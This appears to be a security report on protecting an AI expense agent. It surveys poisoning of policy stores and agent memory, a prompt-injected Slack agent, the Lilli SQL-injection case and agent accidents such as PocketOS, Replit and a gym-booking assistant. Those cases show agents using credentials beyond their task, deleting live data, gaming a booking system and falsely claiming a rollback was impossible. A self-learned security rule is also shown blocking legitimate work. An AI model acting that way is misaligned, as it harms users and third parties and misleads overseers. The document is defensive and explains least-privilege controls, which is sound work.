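An agent that can search again is clearly harder to mislead than a system that searches once. The debate seems less useful than it would from its rates alone, because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nobody had planted a false passage. The last design did well, but it read about 2,600 passages per question instead of ten, and Korn could not determine whether it reasoned better or just had more genuine text to outnumber the false passage.

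These rates may be too optimistic for a company's policies. Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several places, and the model may have learned it in training. A company's expense limit may appear in only one passage, and no model has learned it in training. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that attacks became consistently less successful as the knowledge store grew, but a company with a small policy store cannot rely on that effect. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found that agents looking for security flaws could reject a false document when the source code they were examining contradicted it. The expense agent usually has no such evidence, since a hotel invoice does not show who must approve it.

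Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, attacked a store that more closely resembles a policy knowledge base. It held 60 rules for military drones and robots, and for each command the software gave the model the three most similar rules. The attackers did not know the commands in advance, but they knew the embedding model and the kinds of rule in the store. They wrote one false rule full of words common to many commands, such as "gate", "drone" and "perimeter".

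That rule reached the model for 17 of 20 commands. It scored 0.8436 for the command to secure all the gates, just above the best genuine rule at 0.8315. With five false rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were false. The experiment counted a command as corrupted as soon as a false rule reached the model, so it did not measure how often the drones would have acted wrongly.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports the test closest to the expense company's situation. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 answered employees' questions about an invented company, using a store of ten genuine policy entries. The 15 scenarios included one about the largest expense allowed without the chief financial officer's approval. When an attacker wrote a single false entry directly into the database, the agent gave the false answer in 93% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the wording.

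These experiments used small or older models, and stronger ones might notice more contradictions. However, better resistance to prompt injection might not help. A model can learn to ignore a command hidden in an invoice, but a policy passage with the wrong limit contains no suspicious command, and the agent is supposed to follow the policy.

### Rules that an agent writes for itself

An agent that saves notes from its conversations can add a false rule to the database for an attacker. In Sharma's second experiment, the attacker had no direct access to the database and only talked to the agent, which saved a record of the conversation. The search later retrieved that record in all 150 trials, and the agent gave another user the false answer in 65.3% of them. The agent resisted the false claim in three of the 15 scenarios, where it was implausible, but a new expense limit would probably sound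 ordinary.

The agent's own experience can also mislead it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 36 such risks, describes how isolated experiences accumulate under one-sided feedback until the agent generalises them into an unsafe habit. An expense agent that is thanked for approvals and criticised for refusals could develop such a habit.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) gave seven models made-up records of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. The 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One customer service agent, for example, had learned that refunds bring good ratings and offered them to customers who had not asked. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. Without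 the records, the rate was zero. The team wrote the records to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often agents develop such habits in ordinary use.

A saved rule can also be too strict. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied SED, a defence that examines an agent's harmful actions and writes rules to prevent them. In a simulated Slack workspace, a hidden instruction made the agent add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly identified the harm, but it could then write a rule against adding members in general instead of one against adding them when the instruction comes from untrusted text.

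Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After a single attack, it completed 18, while SED kept blocking the original injection. Later legitimate use raised the success rate to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. SED also sometimes mistook harmless actions for attacks and learned from them, so the problem could arise without an attacker. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often that happened.

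They then tested each new rule before SED saved it. The test generated eight legitimate requests, checked whether the rule would block them, and had the rule rewritten if it was too broad. In a separate batch of runs, this raised the success rate on legitimate requests from 52% to 88%. A simpler method, which showed the rule-writing model one harmless example alongside the attack, reached 82%. With a different model as the agent, the simpler method scored 72% and the test 60%.

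Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, did not follow the hidden instructions, so SED had no attack to learn from. This protects against that kind of attack, but not against SED's misjudgements.

### McKinsey's Lilli platform

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (March 2026) covers an AI system's instructions as well as its documents. It describes how the start-up's automated attack agent targeted the platform, Lilli, on 28 February. The agent found 22 endpoints that required no login. One of them saved users' searches and copied field names from each request straight into an SQL statement, so the agent could insert its own SQL. Within two hours, by CodeWall's account, the agent could read and write the entire production database.

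CodeWall reports that the same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that determine how the platform answers and what it refuses. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single UPDATE statement. It does not claim to have done so and describes its testing as verification only.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not address the prompts or write access.

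An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), describes the vulnerability as credible but the claimed scope as not fully supported by evidence. CodeWall sells security testing, so it benefits from a dramatic account. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the report before publication.

If CodeWall is right, the software that saved searches could also rewrite prompts, which it did not need to do. Excessive permissions were therefore part of the problem, although the fault was in an ordinary web service and not in Lilli's model. A changed system prompt would also have affected more answers than a changed policy passage, because it applies without any search. CodeWall's claim that such a change leaves no log trail is too general, since a database can log changes to prompts as it can for any other data.

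### Protecting the rules

The expense agent only needs to read the policy documents, so the company can start by giving it read-only access. The agent then cannot edit a rule or save its own conclusions among the rules. If it needs to keep notes, it can write them to a separate store that it does not search for policy. Read-only access does not stop a false document from arriving through a partner's feed or an employee's stolen password.

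The company therefore needs to control who can change the policy. It can save each change as a new version, with its author and date, and require a second person to approve it before the agent can retrieve it. The reviewer should see the old and new text side by side, because one extra zero is easy to miss in a long document. This review delays legitimate changes. If the agent also records which version it used for each claim, the company can later find every claim the agent decided under the false limit. Restoring the old document is not enough if the search index or a cache still holds the false passage.

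Sharma proves that automatically screening new entries cannot guarantee protection if the filter is fixed and judges only an entry's content, because an attacker can always write a fluent passage on the right subject that contains a false fact. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that such a passage exists for every question. In the experiments, a filter that looked for suspicious keywords and unusual text lowered the success rate of some attacks from 93% to 87% and had no effect on others.

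Solanki and colleagues report perfect results for their filter, which detects false rules because they mix the vocabulary of different kinds of rule. But the filter might miss a change from €200 to €2,000, which mixes no vocabulary and would hardly alter the rule's embedding. Part of their system also checks retrieved rules against a verified copy of the store. A company with such a copy could let the agent search it instead.

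A signature lets software check where an entry came from without evaluating its content. In Sharma's system, a trusted server computes a signature for each entry from its text, the session, the time and a secret key, and the search ignores entries without a valid signature. This lowered the success rate of attacks through direct database writes to 0% in every variant, while the share of ordinary questions answered correctly stayed at 90%. The check takes less than a microsecond per entry, but replacing the key invalidates everything signed with the old one.

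A false entry can still have a valid signature. When a legitimate user added the false entry through the agent, the server signed it and the attack worked as before. The company should therefore sign only policies that a person has reviewed. The company also cannot tell from signatures that someone has deleted a rule or that a correctly signed entry is out of date.

Sharma's second defence is meant for false entries with valid signatures. The software finds the 20 most relevant entries, draws five at random and lets the model answer from those. It does this five times, a judging model labels each answer, and the majority label wins. If one of the 20 entries is false, a draw misses it with probability

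C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 0.75.

The attacker needs the false entry in at least three of the five draws, which has a probability of 10.4%. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. With three false entries among the 20, the upper bound rises to 68.4%, so the method works only against an attacker who can add very few false entries.

It also requires ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 85%. A genuine rule that appears in only one entry is as likely to be missing from a draw as a false one. In a live system, the judging model would also need some independent way to know which limit is right. For a fixed number like the expense limit, the company could more simply protect it by storing it elsewhere.

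The company can keep the €200 limit in code, or in a settings table that the agent cannot write to, and have the software refuse any larger approval by the agent. The altered document would still mislead the agent, but the agent's approvals would no longer let any of the €48,000 bypass the manager. The refusals, up to 80 a month, would also alert the company that something was wrong.

This works only for rules that software can check. Deciding whether a dinner had a business purpose takes judgement, so the agent still has to read and apply the policy. If someone changed the policy to allow private dinners, the agent could approve them up to the hard limit of €200 each.

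## Data damaged without an attacker, and how it is recovered

An agent with excess permissions can destroy a company's data without an attacker. This happened to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. An agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

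### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting provider Railway. According to Crane, the deletion happened like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
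2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage unit on which Railway keeps a database.
3. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
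5. The volume held the production data. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover any of the data.

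Railway recovered the recent data, which early reports, relying on Crane's post, had described as lost. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data back and explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The API request had also deleted the entries for the ordinary backups, which made them look unavailable on the customer's screen.

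Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes. Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower token might still not have saved the database, because these limits restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token for the live site's domains would presumably have to work in the production environment, where it could probably also delete the volume.

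### Three similar accidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system was to change, but the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development should never be able to delete live data, and the company began to separate development and live databases automatically.

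In July 2026, a developer lost a website's live database after connecting Claude Opus 5 directly to it and letting the agent run commands, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026). The agent used `migrate diff`, a harmless-sounding command in the database tool Prisma that compares versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma needs a temporary "shadow" database, which it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live one.

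Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions. Two tables did not reappear because the instructions had never included them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources. The evidence is weaker than for PocketOS, where the hosting provider confirmed the deletion, because this account comes from the developer's own Reddit post about a personal project.

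The third accident harmed someone other than the user. An Australian named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on Anthropic's Claude, to book his gym classes. The assistant found a way around the gym's time limit and booked classes months ahead. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The assistant tested this by removing the person in first place, then told Andrew he was now third. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 30 April.

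Andrew asked the agent to reverse the change, but it replied that it could not restore the person, who would have to rejoin the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

This time the excess permission came from the gym's software. Andrew had given the assistant only his own access. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the booking system did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking, and did not enforce the limits shown on its website. In effect, any member could cancel anyone's booking, though a person using the website would probably never have noticed.

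The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. Its notice relies on ABC's report, so it does not independently confirm the story. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism about his account. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the gym's software supplier would not discuss specific security matters.

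The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Right held | Right needed | Action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to the production database | Write access to a development copy | Deleted live records during a freeze | Lemkin rolled the database back |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token, including deletion of volumes | Access to staging | Deleted the production volume | Railway restored all data within three days |
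| Gym, April 2026 (reported in August) | Cancellation of any member's place | Booking and cancelling the user's own classes | Removed a stranger from a waiting list | None by the assistant |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Unrestricted access to the live database | Limited access to the live database, plus a temporary one | Wiped 22 tables | Partial, from backups and other sources |

### The dispute over the cause

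One explanation of these accidents is that the model guessed and ignored its instructions. Crane had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories will usually refuse to do what the gym assistant did.

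The other explanation is that the infrastructure should never have allowed the action. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, called the PocketOS deletion "an access control failure" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, goes further and describes such losses in general as failures of tools, not agents. Both companies would benefit commercially if customers agreed. Crane, who lost the data, blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups.

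The two explanations make different predictions. If the model's judgement is the main cause, a better model with the same access should do far less damage, and people with that access should rarely make such a mistake. If the infrastructure is the main cause, people should make the same mistake too, and losses should fall when a provider changes its system, even if customers keep using the same models.

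A post on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), supports the second explanation. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer tried to resolve a conflict between two volumes by deleting one with the same API command, but deleted the one that contained the production data. The customer describes this as their own mistake and mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. The employee did not mention the disaster backups.

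Other evidence suggests that the model matters too. Crane's token had done no harm until an agent went looking for a credential, and few engineers whose test credential didn't match would search unrelated files for another. In the ToolPrivBench experiments, models with identical access differed widely in how often they chose privileged tools. Claude Opus 5, which wiped the personal website, is newer than the model that deleted PocketOS's data, so newer models have not ended such accidents. These cases don't show whether accidents have become rarer, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without one.

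The two causes can be combined in a simple formula. If a company runs n agent sessions a year, each session has a probability p of a destructive mistake, and one mistake costs L on average, then

expected yearly loss = n × p × L.

The model mainly affects p, the chance that a session goes wrong, while the infrastructure mainly affects L, the resulting loss (and also p, if it requires confirmation). Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a year and one in 5,000 goes wrong. It should expect two mistakes a year, and a model with half the error rate would still make one. With delayed deletion, a mistake by either model would cause a short interruption instead of the loss of a database. The company can also test delayed deletion in an afternoon, whereas it would need many thousands of trials to measure a p this small. It therefore makes sense to fix the infrastructure first, even if the model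 was at fault.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this answer as a written confession, and Guccione called it revealing.

The model generated this answer when Crane asked for an explanation. It could correctly list the command and the rules it had received because they were in the session record, but it had no comparable record of why it had produced the command. "I guessed" may describe what happened, or it may only be the most plausible continuation after an angry question. Futurism similarly called Crane's account not wholly reliable because it leaned on the AI's self-diagnosis.

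In the Replit case, the agent correctly admitted that it had destroyed the data but falsely stated that a rollback was impossible. If Lemkin had believed the second claim, he might have given up on data he could recover. A company that investigates an accident should work from the recorded commands, the token's scope and the provider's logs rather than the agent's account, and test for itself whether a recovery method works.

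### Four ways to recover data

Delayed deletion is the simplest way to keep deleted data recoverable. The system hides the deleted object at once but erases it only later, so someone can still restore it. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through the dashboard, and since the PocketOS case it has done the same for deletions requested through the API.

The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. Railway's delay also does not cover commands inside a database. Another customer, docrocket-mad, lost a whole group of tables to a single SQL command and, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same help as PocketOS. According to the pinned reply, the volume was intact and Railway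 could not undo individual SQL commands for a customer who had made no backups. The expense agent's DELETE right also acts inside the database, so a grace period for deleted volumes would not protect the company's claims.

To recover damaged data, the company needs backups stored separately from it. A copy on the same volume is lost if the volume is deleted, and a copy elsewhere is little safer if the agent's token can delete both. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* adds that a backup is unverified until someone has restored it.

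An ordinary backup lacks everything entered after it was made. Point-in-time recovery can restore those later entries. The database writes each change to a log, which the software continuously copies to separate storage. To recover the data, the software starts from a full copy of the database and replays the log until just before the bad command. Railway restores the result as a new database instead of overwriting the old one, so the company can compare the two and copy back only what it needs.

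Restoring a whole database to an earlier point also removes the good changes made since then. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, warns that a rollback affects the entire development environment, including any changes to the database.

A row history allows more precise recovery. Each time a row changes, the database saves the old value, the login that made the change and the time in a separate table. If the expense agent overwrites a hotel's bank account, the company can look up the old number and restore only that field. The agent must have no write access to the history, for the same reason it should not be able to edit the audit log.

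Sometimes even restoring one old value is wrong, because later changes depend on it. Suppose the company has a travel budget of €10,000. The agent deducts €900 for a claim it should have rejected, then correctly deducts €300 for another, which leaves €8,800. Resetting the budget to €10,000 would undo both deductions. The company should instead add €900 back, which gives the correct €9,700. This is a compensating transaction, a new entry that offsets the effect of an earlier one and leaves both in the records.

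Some actions have no matching function to reverse them. Undoing the gym assistant's change would have required putting the removed person back in first place, but the assistant could find no function for that. Before giving an agent permission to take an action, a company should check whether the system offers a way to reverse it.

### Wrong updates that nobody notices

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes because software stops working when its database is gone, but a wrong update may cause no error. Suppose a hotel chain tells the expense company that one of its hotels has a new bank account, and the expense agent misreads the message and changes the account for fifty hotels. Every field still contains a valid account number, so the first sign of trouble may be a hotel asking weeks later why nobody has paid its bill.

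Backups made before a mistake may expire before anyone discovers it. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. Monthly backups run every 30 days, so when an agent wrongly changes account numbers, the latest monthly backup is up to 30 days old and will expire 59 to 89 days later. If the company discovers the problem after 100 days, none of these backups contains the old account numbers.

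Restoring the whole database from an older backup stored elsewhere would erase about 3,300 claims, the number the company handles in 100 days. The company would have to restore only the fifty account numbers. An employee would need to check each one, because some of the hotels may have legitimately changed their bank accounts since the backup. A row history makes this much easier, because all fifty wrong changes would have the same login and almost the same time.

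The company would also have to find any copies of the wrong account numbers. Other agents may have put them in reports, supplier lists or saved notes, and correcting the database does not correct those copies.

### Payments that have already left

A database backup contains only a record of a payment, so restoring it does not bring back the money. If the company has paid a €900 hotel bill into the wrong account, it has to ask its bank to recall the transfer. Whether that works often depends on whether the recipient cooperates and still has the money. A compensating transaction can correct the company's books, but it may only record a loss.

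Restoring old data can cause a second payment. If the company restores its database to a point before it paid the hotel, the claim's status changes from "paid" back to "approved", and the payment system may send another €900. PocketOS had a related problem while running on its three-month-old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. After any restoration, the expense company should keep payments switched off until it has compared its claims with the bank's records.

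Payments are hard to reverse, so it is best to catch a mistake before the money leaves. As with delayed deletion, the company could wait two days before paying into a newly changed bank account. During that time, it would ask the hotel to confirm the change, using contact details it already had. Some hotels would get their money two days later.

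## Limiting what the database accepts from an agent

The expense agent's service account can run all four SQL operations on all four stores, so the database carries out almost anything the model proposes. An administrator can restrict the account without changing the model. Suppose the company uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and keeps its tables in a schema (a named group of tables) called `expenses`.

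### A login with few rights

PostgreSQL calls a login a role. A new role can do nothing with the company's tables until an administrator grants it rights, unless someone has already granted those rights to everybody. The administrator therefore creates a role for this agent alone and adds what the agent's job requires:

```sql
CREATE ROLE expense_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA expenses TO expense_agent;
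GRANT SELECT ON expenses.policies TO expense_agent;
GRANT SELECT (claim_id, employee_id, amount, description, status)
  ON expenses.claims TO expense_agent;
GRANT INSERT (claim_id, advice, reason)
  ON expenses.recommendations TO expense_agent;
```

The agent can now read the policy documents but not edit them. Its grant on the claims covers individual columns and excludes the payee's bank account, so the agent can't read or change it. The agent writes its advice to managers in a new `recommendations` table. The agent's role has no rights on the approvals or the audit log. If the company later adds an agent that corrects bank details, that agent gets its own role, and the expense agent's rights stay unchanged.

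A grant permits an operation on an object, but it can't express a condition such as "only claims that are still open". Row-level security supports such conditions. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes it as an addition to grants that restricts which rows each user can read, insert, update or delete.

```sql
ALTER TABLE expenses.claims ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY agent_reads_open_claims ON expenses.claims
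  FOR SELECT TO expense_agent USING (status = 'submitted');
```

The agent no longer sees claims that the company has already paid. Arenadata's *Row security policies* explains that once row security is on, a role with no policy of its own gets no rows. The administrator therefore has to write policies for the table's other users too, including the payment system, which otherwise sees no claims. Row security also doesn't cover operations on a whole table, such as TRUNCATE, which empties it, so only the grants can prevent those.

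According to PostgreSQL's manual, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass the row policies, and a table's owner normally does too. If a developer creates the tables and then gives the agent the same login, the policies normally won't apply to the agent.

A view can also limit what an agent reads. It is a stored query that a login can use like a table, and it can show things that a column grant can't, such as only the last four digits of a bank account number. By default, a view reads the underlying table with its owner's rights, so the agent needs no access to the table itself, but the view may also show rows that a policy would have hidden from the agent.

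Constraints are rules that every row has to satisfy, whichever login writes it:

```sql
ALTER TABLE expenses.approvals
  ADD UNIQUE (claim_id),
  ADD CHECK (approver <> 'expense_agent' OR amount <= 200);
```

The database now refuses a second approval for the same claim and any approval above €200 in the agent's name. But the €200 check applies to one row at a time, so it can't limit the day's total. It also depends on the approver column being accurate, so a false €900 approval in a manager's name would pass.

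### A procedure for small approvals

The agent still has to approve small claims. A stored procedure, which is code saved in the database that a login can run by name, lets it do so without the right to write approvals directly. (PostgreSQL calls the type used here a function.) The procedure normally runs with the caller's rights, but if its definition contains SECURITY DEFINER, it runs with its owner's rights. The consultancy CYBERTEC (2019) calls this option powerful but dangerous.

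```sql
CREATE TABLE expenses.agent_totals (
  day   date PRIMARY KEY,
  total numeric NOT NULL CHECK (total <= 2000)
);

CREATE FUNCTION expenses.approve_small_claim(p_claim bigint)
RETURNS void LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = expenses, pg_temp
SET timezone = 'UTC'
AS $$
DECLARE v record;
BEGIN
  SELECT c.amount, c.payee_account INTO v
  FROM claims c
  JOIN receipts r  ON r.claim_id = c.claim_id
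                  AND r.amount = c.amount
                  AND r.uploaded_by = c.employee_id
  JOIN employees e ON e.employee_id = c.employee_id AND e.active
  WHERE c.claim_id = p_claim AND c.status = 'submitted'
    AND c.amount > 0 AND c.amount <= 200
  FOR UPDATE OF c;
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'claim % needs a manager', p_claim;
  END IF;

  INSERT INTO agent_totals AS t VALUES (current_date, v.amount)
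  ON CONFLICT (day) DO UPDATE SET total = t.total + excluded.total;

  INSERT INTO approvals (claim_id, approver, amount, payee_account)
  VALUES (p_claim, 'expense_agent', v.amount, v.payee_account);
  UPDATE claims SET status = 'approved' WHERE claim_id = p_claim;
  INSERT INTO audit_log (claim_id, action, login)
  VALUES (p_claim, 'approved', session_user);
END $$;

REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION expenses.approve_small_claim FROM PUBLIC;
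GRANT  EXECUTE ON FUNCTION expenses.approve_small_claim TO expense_agent;
```

The agent supplies only a claim number. The procedure takes the amount and the payee from the claim and enters the approver itself, so the agent can't put a manager's name on the approval. It then requires that the claimant still works for the company and has uploaded a receipt for the same amount. The amount must be above zero because a negative claim would lower the day's total and allow more approvals.

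The procedure adds each amount to the total for the current day. If the total would exceed €2,000, the constraint on `agent_totals` causes an error, and the database cancels the whole call. When two calls arrive together, the second has to wait until the first has finished. If the procedure instead added up the day's approvals first and then decided, both calls could read a total of €1,900 and each approve another €100, which would bring the total to €2,100. The procedure also sets its own time zone, since a session could otherwise change its time zone, move to another date and start a new total.

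The `search_path` line fixes the list of schemas in which PostgreSQL looks up table names, which a caller can normally change. Without that line, an agent that could create a temporary table called `receipts` might get the procedure to read invented receipts with the owner's authority, making the procedure a confused deputy too. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends fixing the list inside the function with temporary tables last, keeping untrusted users from creating objects in any schema, and removing everyone's default right to run the function. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* treats tight control over who can define objects as the strongest protection, so the agent should never be able to create or alter a procedure, even if it is good at SQL.

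The checks are only as reliable as the tables they read. A separate program has to enter the amount on each receipt, because the expense agent would otherwise be checking its own work. A forged receipt with the right amount passes the checks whichever program enters the amount.

| Store | Rights before | Rights after | What a bad run can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Read, add, change and delete everything | Read five columns of open claims | Leak what it reads |
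| Approvals | Read, add, change and delete everything | None directly; the procedure adds approvals up to €200 | Approve up to €2,000 a day in claims that pass the checks |
| Policy documents | Read, add, change and delete everything | Read | Misapply a rule |
| Audit log | Read, add, change and delete everything | None directly; the procedure adds an entry for each approval | Nothing |
| Recommendations | Did not exist | Add | Mislead a manager |

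Someone has to write and test a procedure for every kind of change the agent makes. That is feasible for an agent that approves claims, but not for a general assistant whose tasks nobody can predict. Conditions that depend on the conversation or on other systems are also hard to check in a database procedure, so companies often check them in a separate policy engine.

### The exposure before and after

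Suppose 250 claims averaging €300 are pending when a run goes wrong, because of an injected instruction or the model's own mistake. With the old account, the agent could approve all of them, which comes to 250 × €300 = €75,000. With the procedure, it can approve at most €2,000 a day. If one run in a hundred goes wrong, the upper bound on the expected loss from false approvals is

before: 0.01 × €75,000 = €750 per run

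after: 0.01 × €2,000 = €20 per run.

These bounds assume that every approval in a bad run is false, that the company pays them all and recovers nothing, and that the agent runs once a day. Real losses would probably be far lower, since most pending claims are honest. The 1% probability is invented, but the bound falls by a factor of 37.5 for any probability that is the same before and after.

The comparison understates the risk from the old account, which could also have raised the amounts on existing claims or added new ones, taking the loss above €75,000. However, the new limit applies per day, so a fault that nobody notices for five days could cost €10,000.

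The cap can also delay honest claims. If small claims average €80, the agent can approve 25 a day, or 750 in a 30-day month. The company handles 1,000 claims a month, and if more than 750 of them are small, the extra ones wait or go to a manager.

The €20 excludes claims that managers approve on the agent's advice. If the bad run recommends all €75,000 for approval and managers wrongly accept a tenth of it by value, the company loses €7,500. This adds €75 to the expected loss per run, nearly four times as much as the procedure allows. No database grant can prevent this, because giving advice is part of the agent's job. The company can show managers the claim and the receipt before the agent's reasons, or leave the reasons out, as the Agent Step-Up experiments suggest.

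### Two older models of integrity

The procedure follows an idea from accounting that Clark and Wilson brought into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that research had focused on keeping data secret, as the US Department of Defense wanted, while businesses mainly need their data to be correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

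A well-formed transaction is a procedure that takes data from one valid state to another. In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data only through certified procedures. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. The expense agent's only entry allows `expense_agent` to run `approve_small_claim` on the claims, the approvals, the daily totals and the log. A procedure that takes untrusted input, such as a hotel's invoice, must either turn it into valid data or reject it. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it, which is another reason to keep the agent from writing its own.

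Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, had proposed rules that do not depend on checking procedures one by one. Every program s and every data object o has an integrity level, il. Under Biba's strict integrity policy,

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), and
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

Under Biba's strict integrity policy, a program can read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to data no more trustworthy than itself. Biba proved that information can then never pass from a lower trust level to a higher one, however many programs relay it.

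This would stop the hidden line in the hotel's invoice from causing a false approval, but it would also stop the agent from working. The invoice comes from outside, so it has a low integrity level, while approvals have a high one. A high-level agent couldn't read the invoice, and a low-level agent couldn't write an approval. The low-level agent also couldn't call `approve_small_claim`, because Biba forbids a program from invoking another program at a higher level.

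Biba offered a more flexible version, the low-water mark policy, in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of what it has read:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

Under this policy, the expense agent would start with the right to approve claims and lose it on opening its first invoice. Biba conceded that the policy is troublesome in practice, since a program can lose access it needs for its own work and regain it only by restarting. In a third version, a program keeps its integrity level whatever it reads but has to check for itself that the data has not corrupted it, which language models can't reliably do.

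The guarantee from Biba's strict policy holds even if the agent is completely deceived, provided the levels are assigned correctly. Clark and Wilson's model lets the company do business, but a programming mistake in any procedure can let bad data through. The company has little choice but to use Clark and Wilson's model for the expense agent, because the agent's job is both to read invoices from strangers and to approve claims. An agent that only updates policy documents could follow Biba's rules and never read outside text.

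### Why the role has to enforce read-only access

Some agents need no write access, and a developer can try to make them read-only in several places. An instruction in the prompt affects only what the model proposes. The developer can also try to block writes in the connector, the program that receives the agent's tool calls and sends SQL to the database, but connectors have repeatedly failed to block them.

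Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL. The connector ran the SQL in each agent request inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses all writes. This design was flawed because the SQL could end the transaction. After that, only the database login's permissions limited the agent, and in many installations those presumably included write access.

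Another researcher had reported the fault in November 2024, eight days after the connector's first release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the published package stayed unpatched and still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August.

Datadog recommends using a restricted database user in any case, which would have stopped the unauthorised writes. The connector also reused connections between calls, a related fault that a restricted user would not have fixed. One user could change a session setting, such as by cutting the query time limit to a millisecond, and make other users' queries on that connection fail. The repaired version closes the connection after each call.

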